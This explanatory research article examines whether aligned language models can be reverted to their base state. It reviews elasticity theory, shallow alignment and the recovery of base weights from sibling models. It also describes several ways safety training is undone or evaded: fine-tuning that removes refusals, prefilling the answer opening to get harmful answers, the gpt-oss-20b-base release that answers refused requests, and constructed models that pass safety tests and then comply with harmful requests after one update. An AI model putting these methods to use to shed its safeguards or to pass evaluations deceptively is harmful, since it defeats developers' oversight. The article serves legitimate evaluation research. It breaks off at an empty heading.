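# Can an aligned language model be returned to its pre-alignment state, and does evaluation depend on it?

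## What would it mean to return a model to its state before alignment?

A large language model is a neural network that takes a stretch of text and gives a probability for every token (a word or piece of a word) that might come next. Developers build the best-known assistants in two broad phases. In pretraining, the network learns to predict the next token across trillions of tokens of ordinary text. The result is a base model, which continues whatever text it gets. Given a question, it may produce an answer or more questions in the same style, because the web has both pages that answer questions and pages that list them. In alignment training, developers turn the base model into an aligned model, an assistant that follows instructions and declines some requests. Safety training is the part of alignment training aimed at harmful requests and conduct.

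A little further training can make many aligned models stop refusing. Whether this restores the base model depends on what "restore" means, and it could mean at least four things.

Returning a model to its state before alignment is mostly a problem for outsiders. A developer can keep a copy of the base model's weights, the billions of numbers that training adjusts, and reload it at any time, but an outside evaluator often has no copy. Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues (2025), in *Olmo 3*, published every checkpoint of their model family along with the data. They also point out that Qwen 3 32B, a model of similar size whose final weights anyone can download, has no public base model. Without one, outsiders have nothing to compare the final model with to see how much of its behavior comes from alignment training.

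### From base model to assistant

Olmo 3 shows how much training can come before alignment. Its pretraining used up to 5.9 trillion tokens. A "midtraining" stage of 100 billion tokens followed, with extra mathematics, code and question answering, and then a stage of 50 or 100 billion tokens for long documents. Alignment training started only after these stages. For the 32-billion-parameter version, the base phase took about 47 days and alignment training about nine.

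Alignment training usually begins with supervised fine-tuning, which continues training on prompts paired with good answers. Preference training then uses comparisons between answers. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues at OpenAI set the pattern in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022). They hired contractors to rank answers and trained a second network, the reward model, to predict the rankings. They then used reinforcement learning to push the language model toward answers with a high predicted reward. Supervised fine-tuning used roughly 13,000 prompts, the reward model 33,000 and reinforcement learning 31,000, which is far less data than pretraining uses. A later method, direct preference optimization, skips the reward model and trains the language model directly on pairs of better and worse answers.

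Reinforcement learning tends to find answers that the reward model overrates, so Ouyang and colleagues added a penalty for drifting. For a prompt x and an answer y, training maximises

reward(x, y) − β · log [ π_RL(y | x) / π_SFT(y | x) ]

Here π_RL is the probability that the model in training gives to the answer, π_SFT is the probability from a fixed copy of the supervised model, and β sets the strength of the penalty. The penalty keeps the model in training close to the supervised model, which already differs from the base model. A separate optional term, which Ouyang and colleagues added to reverse drops in performance on standard language benchmarks, favours high probability on pretraining text.

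Developers now often drop the penalty that keeps a model close to its starting point during reinforcement learning. Ettinger and colleagues removed it and call this common practice. The technical report *DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025) says that the best strength for the penalty varies by domain, and that models sometimes do better at mathematics without it. Standard training therefore doesn't guarantee that an aligned model stays close to its base.

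Safety training is a small part of alignment training. In the preference data for Olmo 3's reasoning model, 11,881 of 200,000 prompts, about 6%, are in the safety category. Undoing a model's alignment training therefore appears to be a much larger task than undoing its refusals.

*LoRA* (Hu, Shen and colleagues, 2021) introduced the low-rank adapter, a small set of added weights that changes a model while its original weights stay fixed. For a weight matrix W₀, training adjusts only two thin matrices, B and A, and the model then runs on W₀ + BA. Anyone who has the adapter can subtract BA to recover W₀, apart from rounding error. Hu and colleagues mention this as a convenience for switching between tasks, but the same subtraction would reverse alignment done with an adapter. Reversal is harder when training changed the original weights themselves, or when the developer merged the adapter and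 published only the sum.

### How far apart are two models?

The probability of a text is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each given the tokens before it. This product quickly becomes tiny as the text gets longer, so researchers add the logarithms of the token probabilities instead. The sum is the text's log-probability, and comparing it across two models shows which one assigns the text a higher probability.

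Alignment training can change these probabilities a lot. *3, 7, 14, 17, 42* (2026) compares how 15 pairs of base and instruction-tuned models pick a number from 30 integers. One base model picked 17 most often, with probability 0.178. Its tuned version picked 15 with probability 0.993 and almost never picked 17.

The usual summary of such differences is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. For distributions P and Q it is

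KL(P‖Q) = Σ P(x) · log₂ [ P(x) / Q(x) ]

which is the average, over texts drawn from P, of the gap in log-probability. It is zero when the distributions match, and it grows when Q gives little probability to things that P produces often. Swapping P and Q generally changes the answer.

For comparison with these numbers, *Establishing a Scale for Kullback-Leibler Divergence in Language Models Across Various Settings* (Kishino, Takase and colleagues, 2025) estimated the divergence between many models on 10,000 ordinary texts. The median between base models and their fine-tuned versions was 0.40 bits per byte of text. Random pairs of models diverged by 0.95 within the same type and 2.2 across types. Small models that differed only in the random seed of their pretraining diverged by about 0.1.

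Compressing a model's weights to 8 bits moved it by a median of 0.44, slightly more than fine-tuning did. The fine-tuning figure may understate the effect of alignment, because the 66 fine-tuned pairs cover many kinds of fine-tuning and the texts come from a general pretraining corpus. A refusal policy mainly affects replies to requests, so these texts could easily miss most of its effect.

### Four senses of reversal

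Reversal, in the broad sense, is any change that takes an aligned model back toward its base model. A recovered model, the product of an attempt at reversal, could match the base model in any of these respects:

1. The same weights: every number in the network has its old value.
2. The same outputs: the two models give the same probability to every continuation of every text.
3. The same score: on some chosen test, such as the share of harmful requests refused, the result is what it was for the base model.
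4. The same response to later training: put both models through any further training run, and their outputs agree at every step.

If two models have identical weights, they will respond identically to later training that uses the same data and settings. If they respond identically to training, their outputs must already be identical, because the comparison includes the start of the run, before any update. Identical outputs in turn guarantee an identical score on any test that depends only on outputs. Identical weights are therefore the strongest condition, and an identical score is the weakest. None of these implications holds in reverse, and the reasons differ.

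An equal score is weak evidence of equal outputs. Suppose that a base model and a recovered model each refuse 5 of 100 harmful test requests. Now give both an ordinary sentence, "She filled the kettle and made a cup of", and look at the next word:

| Next word | Base model | Recovered model |
|---|---|---|
| tea | 0.70 | 0.97 |
| coffee | 0.20 | 0.02 |
| anything else | 0.10 | 0.01 |

The base and recovered models have the same refusal rate and the same most likely next word, but the base model writes "coffee" ten times as often. The KL divergence from the base model to the recovered model is about 0.67 bits for this one next-word prediction (0.36 in the other direction). A refusal test cannot detect this difference because it contains no prompts about kettles.

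The two models might not refuse the same five requests. *Accuracy is Not All You Need* (Dutta, Kwatra and colleagues, 2024) found this pattern in compressed models. Their accuracy stayed close to that of the original models, while individual answers flipped from right to wrong and wrong to right in similar numbers.

Two models with equal outputs can still respond differently to training. Consider a network with two weights whose output is w₂ · w₁ · x. One copy has w₁ = 1 and w₂ = 1, and the other has w₁ = 10 and w₂ = 0.1. Both return x for every x, so no test of their outputs can tell them apart. One training step on a single example with input 1 and target 2, using half the squared error as the loss and a step size of 0.01, moves the first copy's output for that input from 1 to 1.02 and the second's from 1 to 2.00. The gradient for each weight is proportional to the other weight, so the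 second copy's large w₁ causes a large change in its w₂.

Bakman, Yaldiz and colleagues (2026), in *Hair-Trigger Alignment*, proved a general version. Inserting any invertible matrix A and its inverse between two successive layers W₁ and W₂ leaves the outputs unchanged, because W₂A⁻¹ · AW₁ = W₂W₁, but it changes the gradients. With a suitable A, one update on harmless data could make the model produce a forbidden output. They also built language models that passed standard safety tests and then complied with harmful requests after one such update. Both results rely on deliberate constructions, so they show that equal outputs guarantee nothing about how models respond to later training, but not how often ordinary alignment training produces anything similar.

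A milder case can arise without anyone engineering it. *Alignment Dynamics in LLM Fine-Tuning* (Huang, Chen and Dong, 2026) uses an alignment score, the probability that a model's answer to a test prompt counts as aligned. It reports that after later training had weakened a model's safe behaviour, a second round of alignment training took effect faster than the first. A model with a low score can therefore still have a trace, a difference from the base model that remains after measured behaviour has returned to the base level.

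Two models can also respond identically to training without having identical weights. Swapping two neurons in a hidden layer, along with their incoming and outgoing connections, changes the order of the weights but not the function the network computes. Zhao, Walters and Yu (2025) survey this and many related symmetries in *Symmetry in Neural Network Parameter Spaces*. *Generalized Linear Mode Connectivity for Transformers* (2025) describes them for the transformer, the architecture behind most current language models. Gradient descent applies the same rule to every neuron, so the rearranged copy and the original still compute the same function after the same training. The copy would therefore be a perfect recovery for any user or trainer, even though a comparison of weights would show two very different models.

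Fine-tuning is unlikely to shuffle neurons wholesale, so for alignment training this mainly means that a large distance in weights need not mean a large difference in behavior. Kishino and colleagues measured changes in both weights and outputs late in the pretraining of the Pythia models, a public research suite. By their fitted rates, ten times as many training steps produced about ten times the squared distance in weights but only around 1.6 times the divergence in outputs.

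Experimenters can't try every possible training run, so they pick one or two and record a measure such as the number of examples needed before refusals return. Response to training then becomes one more score, and two models can have the same score while producing different outputs.

### Inverse alignment, and why the distance matters

Ji, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Resist Alignment*, gave the idea of going back a formal definition, which they call inverse alignment. Start with a model p₀ and align it on a dataset D_a to obtain p₁. Then perform some operation on p₁ with a dataset D_b that is much smaller than D_a, and call the result p₀′. The operation is inverse alignment if

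ρ(p₀′, p₀) ≤ ε

where ρ is a measure of the distance between two models and ε is the tolerance.

Because of the condition on the size of D_b, this definition covers only reversal that takes little data. Subtracting a known adapter would satisfy it, since that requires no data, but recovering the base model by training on as much data as the developer had used would not.

Almost everything else depends on ρ. Ji and colleagues describe it only as a measure of behavioural and distributional closeness, and they use different measures in different places. Their theory concerns elasticity, the hypothesis that a trained model tends to revert toward the distribution of its much larger pretraining data. There they use compression rate, the number of bits a model needs per symbol to encode a dataset, which amounts to average log-probability. Their experiments use the share of film-review continuations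 that a classifier labels positive, and the average harmfulness that a scoring model assigns to answers. All three measures are averages, so a recovered model can encode half the texts better than the base model did and the other half worse, and still have the same compression rate. These results can therefore support the claim that two models have the same score, but it takes a further argument to show that they produce the same outputs.

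Whether reversal is complete for the two models in the kettle example depends on how ρ measures the distance between them. If ρ is the gap in refusal rates, the distance is zero and reversal is complete. If ρ is KL divergence on ordinary text, reversal is incomplete. If ρ is distance in weights, even a perfect copy of the original model would not count as a full reversal if its neurons were in a different order. If ρ is the largest difference that any later training could bring out, an experimenter can show that two models are far apart but can never show that they are close.

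The tolerance, ε, also has to be chosen carefully. On the scale that Kishino and colleagues provide, an ε of 0.1 bits per byte requires the recovered model to be about as close to its base as two small pretraining runs with different seeds are to each other. With an ε of 0.5, the typical fine-tuned model qualifies before any attempt at reversal. These figures also can't be converted into changed answers at a fixed rate, because the relation between divergence and flipped answers depends on the body of text. *How Divergence Becomes Decision Flips in Compressed Language Models* (2026) sets out to explain this dependence.

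Two researchers using different measures can therefore disagree about how hard it is to reverse alignment in the same model, and both be right. It is more useful to ask how far someone without the original weights can reverse it by each of these measures, and what an evaluator can no longer find out about the model's safety training if the reversal is incomplete.

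## Why does safety training give way so easily to further training?

Small amounts of further training can remove many of an aligned model's refusals, sometimes even when the new data are harmless. One explanation is that a trained model tends to revert toward its pretrained state, so almost any further training moves it somewhat closer to its base model. Another is that refusals depend on a small part of the model's computation, which further training could disable while leaving the model about as far from its base as before.

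Ji and colleagues make the fullest case that aligned models fall back toward their pre-alignment state under further training. Their paper on elasticity, which won a best paper award at the 2025 meeting of the Association for Computational Linguistics, presents a theorem and two sets of experiments, but these support each other less well than they first seem to.

### A language model as a compressor

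The theorem measures how well a model fits a dataset by compression rate, which amounts to average log-probability. A text with probability 1/8 under the model takes 3 bits to store, and one with probability 1/1,024 takes 10. Pretraining minimises the average number of bits, so a dataset the model has learned well takes few bits to store.

Ji and colleagues reason about an idealised language model. They represent each dataset as a tree of binary tokens. Each path from the root to a leaf is a response, and the leaf holds that response's probability. A finite model captures only the top levels of the tree and encodes them as efficiently as possible. Training on several datasets at once gives each leaf the average of its probabilities across them, weighted by dataset size.

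Some datasets are more varied than others and need more bits whatever the model, so Ji and colleagues use a normalised compression rate:

normalised rate = log M − compression rate

Here M is the number of leaves in the pruned tree. A code that treated all M responses as equally likely would need log M bits for each, and the normalised rate is how many fewer bits the model uses per response. If M is 1,024, that code needs 10 bits, so a model that uses 6 has a rate of 4. By this formula a higher rate means a better fit, but Ji and colleagues state that a lower rate is better. This conflict affects how to read their theorem.

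### The factor of k

The theorem has three datasets: D₁ for pretraining, D₂ for alignment, and a small perturbation D₃, the data of some later training. Let k be the size of D₁ divided by the size of D₂, and l the size of D₃ divided by the size of D₂. When k is large and l is small,

dγ₂/dl = Θ( k · dγ₁/dl )

where γ₁ and γ₂ are the normalised rates for the pretraining and alignment data, and Θ hides a constant factor. Ji and colleagues read this as a statement about damage: a small perturbation harms the fit to the alignment data about k times faster than the fit to the pretraining data.

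Suppose that a model is pretrained on 10 billion tokens and aligned on 10 million, so k = 1,000, and is then trained on 100,000 tokens of new data. If its fit to the alignment data worsens by 0.1 bits per token, then under the theorem, with its constant set to 1, its fit to the pretraining data changes by 0.0001 bits per token. Each change totals a million bits over its whole dataset. Ji and colleagues compare this to two springs joined end to end. The same force acts on both, but the stiffer spring, which corresponds to the larger dataset, stretches less.

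The proof assumes that leaf probabilities in every dataset follow a Pareto distribution, a heavy-tailed curve with a shape parameter α. Its last step takes the limit of k · (dγ₁/dl) / (dγ₂/dl) as k grows, and the paper prints the answer as α². The expressions on the lines above give something slightly different:

k(α − 1)(α + 1) / (k + α²) → α² − 1

This slip doesn't change the order of magnitude, because neither constant depends on k and Ji and colleagues assume that α is large.

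The signs are a bigger problem. A model fitted jointly to D₁ and D₂ already stores the two together in the fewest possible bits. At a minimum, a tiny change leaves the total the same to first order, so at l = 0

k · dγ₁/dl + dγ₂/dl = 0

The integrals at the start of the proof satisfy this identity exactly, but the later approximations do not preserve it. The factor of k therefore still holds, but the two changes have opposite signs, so one dataset gains in proportion to what the other loses. In the theorem, both changes are positive.

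The theorem covers new data that are unrelated to both the pretraining and alignment data. Adding such data slightly improves the fit to the alignment data, because the joint model's predictions come almost entirely from the pretraining data and mixing in something unrelated spreads them out more evenly. If the new data instead contradict the alignment data, the fit to the alignment data falls and the fit to the pretraining data rises by 1/k as much. This case is much closer to what elasticity is supposed to describe, but the theorem excludes it by assuming that the datasets are independent.

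The theorem also doesn't account for the order of training. It assumes the model compresses all three datasets together, so it would give the same result if alignment came first and pretraining last. In practice, the pretraining data are usually gone from the training mix by the time someone fine-tunes an aligned model, so they can only influence the result through the weights, which the idealised model doesn't have. So the factor of k gives a decent intuition for why a small dataset is vulnerable, but it doesn't predict what a particular fine-tuning run will do.

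*The Geometry of Alignment Collapse* (2026) gives a rival theory that does track how the weights change. In that account, the curvature of the loss bends fine-tuning into directions where a small movement does a lot of damage to safety. Early in training, this damage grows at least as fast as the fourth power of training time. Doubling the time multiplies the minimum damage by 16, so a smooth process can look like a sudden collapse. This lower bound doesn't include the ratio k.

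### Resistance and rebound

Ji and colleagues divide elasticity into two effects. Resistance is a pretrained model's tendency to keep its original distribution. Rebound is an aligned model's tendency to return quickly toward that distribution under reverse fine-tuning (further training on data that oppose its alignment training).

To test resistance, they fine-tuned Llama 2 7B, Llama 2 13B and Llama 3 8B on three datasets: Alpaca (general instructions), TruthfulQA (questions that invite false answers) and safe answers from BeaverTails (a collection of answers labelled for safety). They saved a checkpoint after each third of the data and had the checkpoints answer prompts held out from training. Then they trained earlier checkpoints on the answers of later ones, which they call forward alignment, and later checkpoints on the answers of earlier ones, which they call inverse alignment. These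 are the training losses for the first two checkpoints on two of the datasets:

| Base model and data | Inverse (second to first) | Forward (first to second) |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B, Alpaca | 0.1589 | 0.2018 |
| Llama 2 13B, Alpaca | 0.1772 | 0.1958 |
| Llama 3 8B, Alpaca | 0.2540 | 0.2573 |
| Llama 2 7B, BeaverTails | 0.2730 | 0.2809 |
| Llama 2 13B, BeaverTails | 0.2419 | 0.2439 |
| Llama 3 8B, BeaverTails | 0.2097 | 0.2156 |

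The inverse loss was lower in all 27 comparisons, though by very different amounts. The smallest gap was 0.0002 and the largest 0.096.

This consistency is less informative than it looks, because the two losses come from different texts. A model's average loss on a text source is the entropy of the source (how unpredictable it is even to a perfect predictor) plus the model's mismatch with it. Suppose the first checkpoint's answers have an entropy of 0.15 and the second's have an entropy of 0.19. Even if each checkpoint were trained to match the other's answers perfectly, with no resistance, their losses would differ by 0.04, about the size of the gap for Llama 2 7B on Alpaca. Subtracting each checkpoint's loss on its own answers would largely remove this problem. Also, the inverse runs all train toward an earlier stage of fine-tuning rather than the base model.

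The rebound test is closer to what people worry about. Ji and colleagues trained Llama 2 7B and Gemma 2B on 1,000, 2,000, 5,000 or 10,000 positive examples, and then on 100 to 2,000 negative ones. The positive and negative examples were favourable and unfavourable film reviews in one version, and safe and unsafe answers in the other. Models trained on more positive examples started with better scores, lost them faster when trained on the negative ones, and ended with worse scores. The scores fell steeply and then levelled off.

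Ji and colleagues then varied the base model. Among Qwen models with 0.5, 4 and 7 billion parameters, the larger models' scores fell faster at first and more slowly afterwards. TinyLlama checkpoints pretrained on 2 to 3 trillion tokens showed the same pattern as pretraining increased, and further runs on film reviews extended it down to checkpoints with 0.1 trillion. The effect also appeared on film reviews in a 72-billion-parameter model, and when the second stage used direct preference optimization. It appeared, too, when the stages were swapped so that models learned from negative reviews first and positive ones second. So elasticity, if it is real, isn't a specific tendency toward bad behaviour.

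The rebound test trains a model on the opposite of what it learned and then checks whether it does the opposite. Even a model with no tendency to return to its pretraining behaviour would pass, as long as it learned from the new examples. The levelling off is also ambiguous. Ji and colleagues read it as the model arriving near its pretraining distribution, but the share of positive reviews can't drop below zero, so the curve has to flatten at some point. Larger models may also just learn more from each example, whatever those examples teach.

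That models with more positive training ended up worse does not fit elasticity well. A spring returns to the same length however far it was stretched. If alignment worked like that, the four groups' scores would fall at different speeds but reach the same level. If they reach different levels after the same negative training, the end state depends on the model's history and can't be a simple return to the base model. Perhaps 10,000 favourable reviews teach a model to write reviews with strong opinions, and a few hundred unfavourable ones then only have to reverse the opinion. That would explain both the speed of the fall and the lower final scores without involving pretraining.

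The theorem doesn't predict this result either. Ten times as much alignment data makes k ten times smaller, which should narrow the gap in sensitivity between alignment and pretraining. The theorem also doesn't predict the effect of pretraining volume. The proof's expression for the change in fit to the alignment data shrinks roughly as 1/k, because the same perturbation is a smaller share of a larger whole. The experimental effects may well be real, but the compression argument doesn't explain them.

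The lower finish might not be general. Huang and colleagues, who explain reversal by two competing forces in training, ran a similar two-stage test, and their models quickly returned to the baseline score however long the first stage had lasted. That behavior looks more like a spring's, at least when measured by the score.

### Does the model actually move toward its base?

A better test of elasticity would fine-tune an aligned model on data unrelated to safety and measure its distance from the base model directly. Bach, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Continual Safety Alignment via Gradient-Based Sample Selection*, did something close to this. They fine-tuned two aligned models on 3,000 examples from Dolly, a set of ordinary instructions and answers. They chose the examples at random in one run and by gradient in the others, taking those that would change the model's weights either the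 most or a moderate amount. Then they measured the KL divergence to the base model and to the original aligned model, and the share of harmful requests the fine-tuned models complied with.

| Model and choice of examples | Divergence, base model | Divergence, aligned model | Harmful requests that succeeded |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 7B, strongest | 0.14 | 0.25 | 18.4% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B, random | 0.15 | 0.23 | 12.7% |
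| Qwen 2.5 7B, middling | 0.18 | 0.17 | 5.8% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, strongest | 0.51 | 0.14 | 15.1% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, random | 0.55 | 0.11 | 9.8% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, middling | 0.68 | 0.06 | 4.9% |

Before this training, the success rate was 2.1% for Qwen and 3.2% for Llama.

Within each model, the runs that damaged safety more also ended closer to the base. This is the best evidence here for elasticity, since nothing in the Dolly data opposes safety. But Llama's most damaging run nearly quintupled its success rate for harmful requests and, by these figures, still left it more than three times as far from its base as from its aligned starting point. Safety can evidently erode a lot while a model stays mostly where alignment training put it. Qwen, however, ended up nearer its base. The comparison omits the aligned models before fine-tuning, so we can't tell what fraction of the way back either model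 went.

The movement may also come from learning to write tersely. Bach and colleagues found that the examples with the strongest pushes were mostly short-answer tasks, where a chatty aligned model has to learn to be brief. That could bring the model closer to its base without any stored tendency to return to it. They also checked whether the gradients of these examples line up with the direction from the aligned weights to the base weights, and found small correlations in parts of the last layer and none in the middle layers. They call this support preliminary.

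### Changes in the first few words

If refusals can weaken while a model stays close to its aligned state, they probably depend on a small part of its behaviour. According to research on shallow alignment, much of that part comes at the start of the answer.

In *The Unlocking Spell on Base LLMs*, Lin, Ravichander and colleagues (2023) used aligned models to answer 1,000 prompts and checked how the corresponding base model ranked each token in the answers. For Llama 2 7B, the aligned model's token was also the base model's top choice 77.7% of the time. Across three pairs of models, only 5–7% of the tokens fell outside the base model's top three. These were mostly words of style and caution, such as "However", "Thank" and "sorry", and the two models' predictions grew more alike later in the answer.

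That 77.7% overstates how similar the models are. In the kettle example, this method would count no shift, because both models rank "tea" first. The base model was also given the aligned model's answer up to that point, and a polite opening sentence indicates what kind of text should follow. If the base model had started the answer itself, it might have written something else entirely.

In 2024 Qi and colleagues named the pattern and tied it to safety, finding that on harmful requests, aligned and base models differ mainly in the first few tokens of the answer. Bach, Nguyen and colleagues measured this on Llama 3.1 8B in *Rethinking Deep Alignment Through the Lens of Incomplete Safety Learning* (2026). The KL divergence between the aligned and base models started at about 1.8 and fell to about 0.5 by the nineteenth token. The remaining divergence isn't negligible, because divergences add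 up along a text. Ten later tokens at 0.5 contribute more than two early ones at 1.8. The early tokens matter most for refusals, because an answer that opens with an apology rarely goes on to comply, but the later tokens also matter for recovering the base model's outputs.

Why does training leave this pattern? The same researchers point to the way models generate text. An early token affects every later prediction, so training pushes on it from many directions, while a late token affects little besides itself. Young (2026), in *Why Is RLHF Alignment Shallow?*, proved a sharper result for reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the method that Ouyang and colleagues used. Let h_t be the expected harm of an answer given its first t tokens. The training signal at position t is then

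Cov( h_t , ∇ log P(y_t | earlier tokens) )

averaged over the possible earlier tokens. The covariance runs over the choices for token y_t, and the second term is the direction in which the weights must move to make that choice more likely. If every choice leads to the same expected harm, the covariance is zero and the position gets no signal.

Suppose a model is equally likely to open an answer with "Sorry" or "Sure", and that answers opening with "Sorry" are always harmless while those opening with "Sure" are always harmful. Expected harm is 0.5 before the first token, then becomes 0 or 1 and stays there, so only the first token receives a training signal. Young uses the term "harm horizon" for the point after which harm is fully determined, and concludes that the model's predictions beyond it stay the same as the base model's.

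Real models only roughly fit this picture. Supervised fine-tuning trains on every token of the model answer, so the signal doesn't stop at the horizon. Young infers that positions with no signal don't change, which treats each position as if it had its own parameters. A transformer uses the same weights at all positions, so training on the first token can shift the hundredth. The analysis also includes a penalty for moving away from the base model, and developers now often drop such penalties. These differences may be why measured divergence falls along the answer but doesn't reach zero.

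The result explains why a different objective can produce a different pattern. Young considers adding a reward for turning back toward a refusal partway through a harmful answer. If the base model would turn back with probability p₀ at some point beyond the horizon, the optimal model under the new objective has its log-odds of turning back, log(p₀ / (1 − p₀)), raised by a fixed amount β that depends on the size of the reward. With p₀ = 0.01 and β = 5, the probability rises from 1% to about 60%. *ShallowDefend* (2026) describes a model trained to assess a request before deciding how to answer. Its divergence from the untrained version spreads over the whole assessment, peaks near the decision and then fades, which is close to what a training signal would produce if it lasted only until harm was settled.

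Shallow alignment explains why refusals are fragile without assuming any pull toward pretraining. If a few early predictions decide whether the model refuses, further training only has to change those predictions, and it can leave the rest of alignment training in place. Bach and colleagues' work on incomplete safety learning also provides some causal evidence. When they fixed the opening of the answer in advance, Llama 3.1 8B Instruct produced harmful answers 47.5% of the time. Penalising tokens that the base model favours cut this to 0.2%.

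The evidence doesn't cover all of alignment, or even all of safety. The survey *EvalSafetyGap* (2026) finds it consistent with shallow changes in selected models and settings, but says it doesn't establish that post-training affects only style. Circuits linked to refusal in one model show that some of that model's refusal behaviour is separable, but other kinds of safe behaviour could work differently.

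### Superficial in one direction

"Shallow" describes where in an answer the changes fall, while the superficial alignment hypothesis, which Zhou and colleagues proposed in 2023, is about what kind of change alignment makes. Under this hypothesis, a model's "knowledge and capabilities are learned almost entirely during pre-training", and alignment teaches it which formats to use with people. If that is right, it may seem to follow that alignment is a thin layer that should be easy to remove.

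Vergara-Browne, Patil and colleagues (2026), in *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity*, describe three kinds of evidence for the hypothesis. A thousand examples can turn a base model into a good instruction-follower, adapters with under 1% of a model's parameters can do much the same, and sometimes a careful prompt is enough, with no change to the weights. Lake, Choi and Durrett (2024), in *From Distributional to Overton Pluralism*, pushed prompting furthest, using well-chosen examples and hints about content to get answers from base versions of Llama 2 and Mistral that were as similar to an aligned model's as aligned models' answers are to each other. *Extracting and Understanding the Superficial Knowledge in Alignment* tries to measure the superficial share directly, by isolating what a model can gain from simple restyling at the final step, where it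 selects each token.

Critics reply that on many tasks performance keeps improving through a lot of post-training, which is odd if the capability was there all along. Vergara-Browne and colleagues think both sides are arguing over undefined words, and they propose a measure. The complexity of a task, given a model, is the length of the shortest program that reaches a chosen score when it can use the model's weights:

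C(T_δ | θ) = min { length(P) : score of P with access to θ ≥ δ }

T is the task, δ the target score, θ the weights and P a program, which may contain training data, an adapter or a prompt. In these terms, the hypothesis is that many hard tasks have short programs once a pretrained model is available. Nobody can compute the length of the shortest program, but any program that reaches the target score gives an upper limit. In tests on mathematics, translation and instruction following, programs as small as 151 kilobytes were enough for strong performance on some tasks. The best performance from a purely pretrained model could require programs of megabytes or gigabytes, and post-training cut that size by several orders of magnitude. So alignment training may add little new knowledge and still make existing knowledge much easier to reach.

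None of this shows that the original model is easy to recover. A one-line program can set every number in a file to zero, but restoring the file takes as much information as the file held. Alignment destroys far less, but it does discard some variety. Lake and colleagues drew five answers to each of a set of contested questions and found that the overlap in their words was 0.17 for the Llama 2 base model and 0.36 for the aligned version. They found that most of what disappeared was unhelpful, but recovering the base model means restoring the unhelpful answers too, at their original probabilities. A short recipe for making a base model helpful doesn't contain that information.

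## How close have attempts to recover a base model come?

The strictest kind of recovery would get back the original weights. Nobody can calculate these from one aligned model alone, and a single weight is enough to show why. Suppose that a weight in the aligned model is 0.73. It equals the base weight plus whatever alignment training added:

0.73 = base + change

If a weight in the aligned model is 0.73, the base weight might have been 0.70 with a change of 0.03, or 0.75 with a change of −0.02. Any base weight fits, because there is one equation and two unknowns. A model with 7 billion weights gives 7 billion of these equations and 14 billion unknowns, so more computing power doesn't help.

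Knowing something about how training changed the weights helps to recover the base model. If an aligned weight is 0.73 and training moved no weight by more than 0.05, the base weight must lie between 0.68 and 0.78. Someone who has the low-rank adapter can subtract it from the aligned weights. But knowing only that the change has the form BA isn't enough, because every choice of the thin matrices B and A gives another candidate for the base model.

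### Recovering weights from sibling models

Recovery becomes possible with several aligned models that share a base. In *Recovering the Pre-Fine-Tuning Weights of Generative Models*, Horwitz, Kahana and Hoshen (2024) recovered the original weights almost exactly from sets of such models. Each model differed from the base by its own low-rank change, already merged into the weights, and the recovery did not use the separate adapters.

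Siblings help because they share the same base, so each one adds more equations than unknowns. A weight matrix with 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns holds about 16.8 million numbers. If the change has rank 64 (B has 64 columns and A has 64 rows), B and A together hold about 0.5 million. One aligned model then gives 16.8 million equations for 17.3 million unknowns, while eight siblings give 134 million equations for 21 million unknowns. This is only a rough guide, since two siblings would be enough by this count, but Horwitz and colleagues used eight or twelve for their language model.

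Horwitz and colleagues tested recovery on Mistral 7B, whose base version is public, so they could check the result. They made 15 versions of it by supervised fine-tuning on random subsets of one dataset, then trained each further with direct preference optimization. Before recovery, the preference-trained versions had a typical squared error of about 10⁻¹⁰ per weight relative to the base. Using eight of them, the researchers reduced the squared error to about 10⁻²², which means an individual weight was off by roughly 10⁻¹¹. Storing a weight of 0.01 in a common 16-bit format can introduce a much larger rounding error, up to 3 × 10⁻⁵, so for practical purposes the recovered weights are the original ones.

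Some layers may have been recovered less accurately than this average suggests, because Horwitz and colleagues averaged the errors on a logarithmic scale to keep a few badly recovered layers from dominating the result. On 100 test prompts, the recovered models wrote text much closer to the base model's than the siblings did, but the closeness varied widely between runs with the twelve siblings that had only supervised fine-tuning. Larger changes are also harder to undo. In a small image classifier, five siblings were enough for changes of rank 8 to 16, but recovery was much worse at rank 32.

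An outsider may not be able to find a suitable set of siblings for an aligned language model. Horwitz and colleagues found five suitable adapters for the image generator Stable Diffusion that users had posted online. But they trained the Mistral siblings themselves, and in 2024 they knew of no developer that had released several versions of a foundation model aligned with low-rank adapters.

Researchers have called recovery after full fine-tuning, which can change every weight independently, the "probably hardest case". The algebra supports this, because each additional model fine-tuned from the same base adds as many unknowns as equations, leaving more unknowns than equations. Recovery would need other knowledge about how training changed the weights.

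### The case of gpt-oss-20b-base

It may still be possible to get close to the base model's outputs with only one aligned model. Jack Morris, a PhD student at Cornell Tech and a researcher at Meta, tried this in August 2025 with gpt-oss-20b. OpenAI had just published the weights of this reasoning model, but not those of its base model. Morris reasoned that if most of the pretrained knowledge was still in the weights, a small change might bring the old behaviour back. He did some further training on web text and released the result as gpt-oss-20b-base.

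Some people objected to the name. Morris replied that he had "recovered the base model's *distribution* with some error" and was not claiming to have recovered the weights (VentureBeat, 2025). His claim is about the model's outputs, and it is much stronger than saying that the model no longer refuses.

Some of the behaviour does look like a base model's. Morris's model card on Hugging Face, *gpt-oss-20b-base*, includes a sample in which the prompt asks for the capital of France. The model continues with more quiz questions, about the president of Peru, the largest country in Africa and the author of Harry Potter. It no longer reasons step by step by default, and it answers requests that gpt-oss-20b refuses. It also reproduced word for word passages from three of the six books Morris tried.

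Other behaviour did not revert to that of a base model. When a prompt is formatted as a conversation between a human and an assistant, the model sometimes still replies like a polite chatbot. With the original chat template, the fixed markup used around each message in gpt-oss prompts, it can still do reasoning tasks, though somewhat less well. Morris warns in the model card that it won't work as a base model with that template.

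The chatbot replies are ambiguous, because the web has many conversations with AI assistants and a real base model would sometimes imitate them. The reasoning is harder to explain as imitation, since the template belongs to the assistant OpenAI trained. Perhaps alignment training taught gpt-oss-20b how an assistant behaves and also made it treat almost any text as part of a chat. Training on web text could stop it from treating other text as chat but leave the assistant's behaviour mostly intact for prompts that call for it.

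The book passages are the best evidence that something from pretraining was recovered, because the model is unlikely to have learned them from a modest sample of web text. But they show only that the passages were still in the weights. A model could reproduce them exactly yet assign quite different probabilities from its base to all other text. It's also unclear how many of the six the real base model would have reproduced.

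### Checking a recovery without the original

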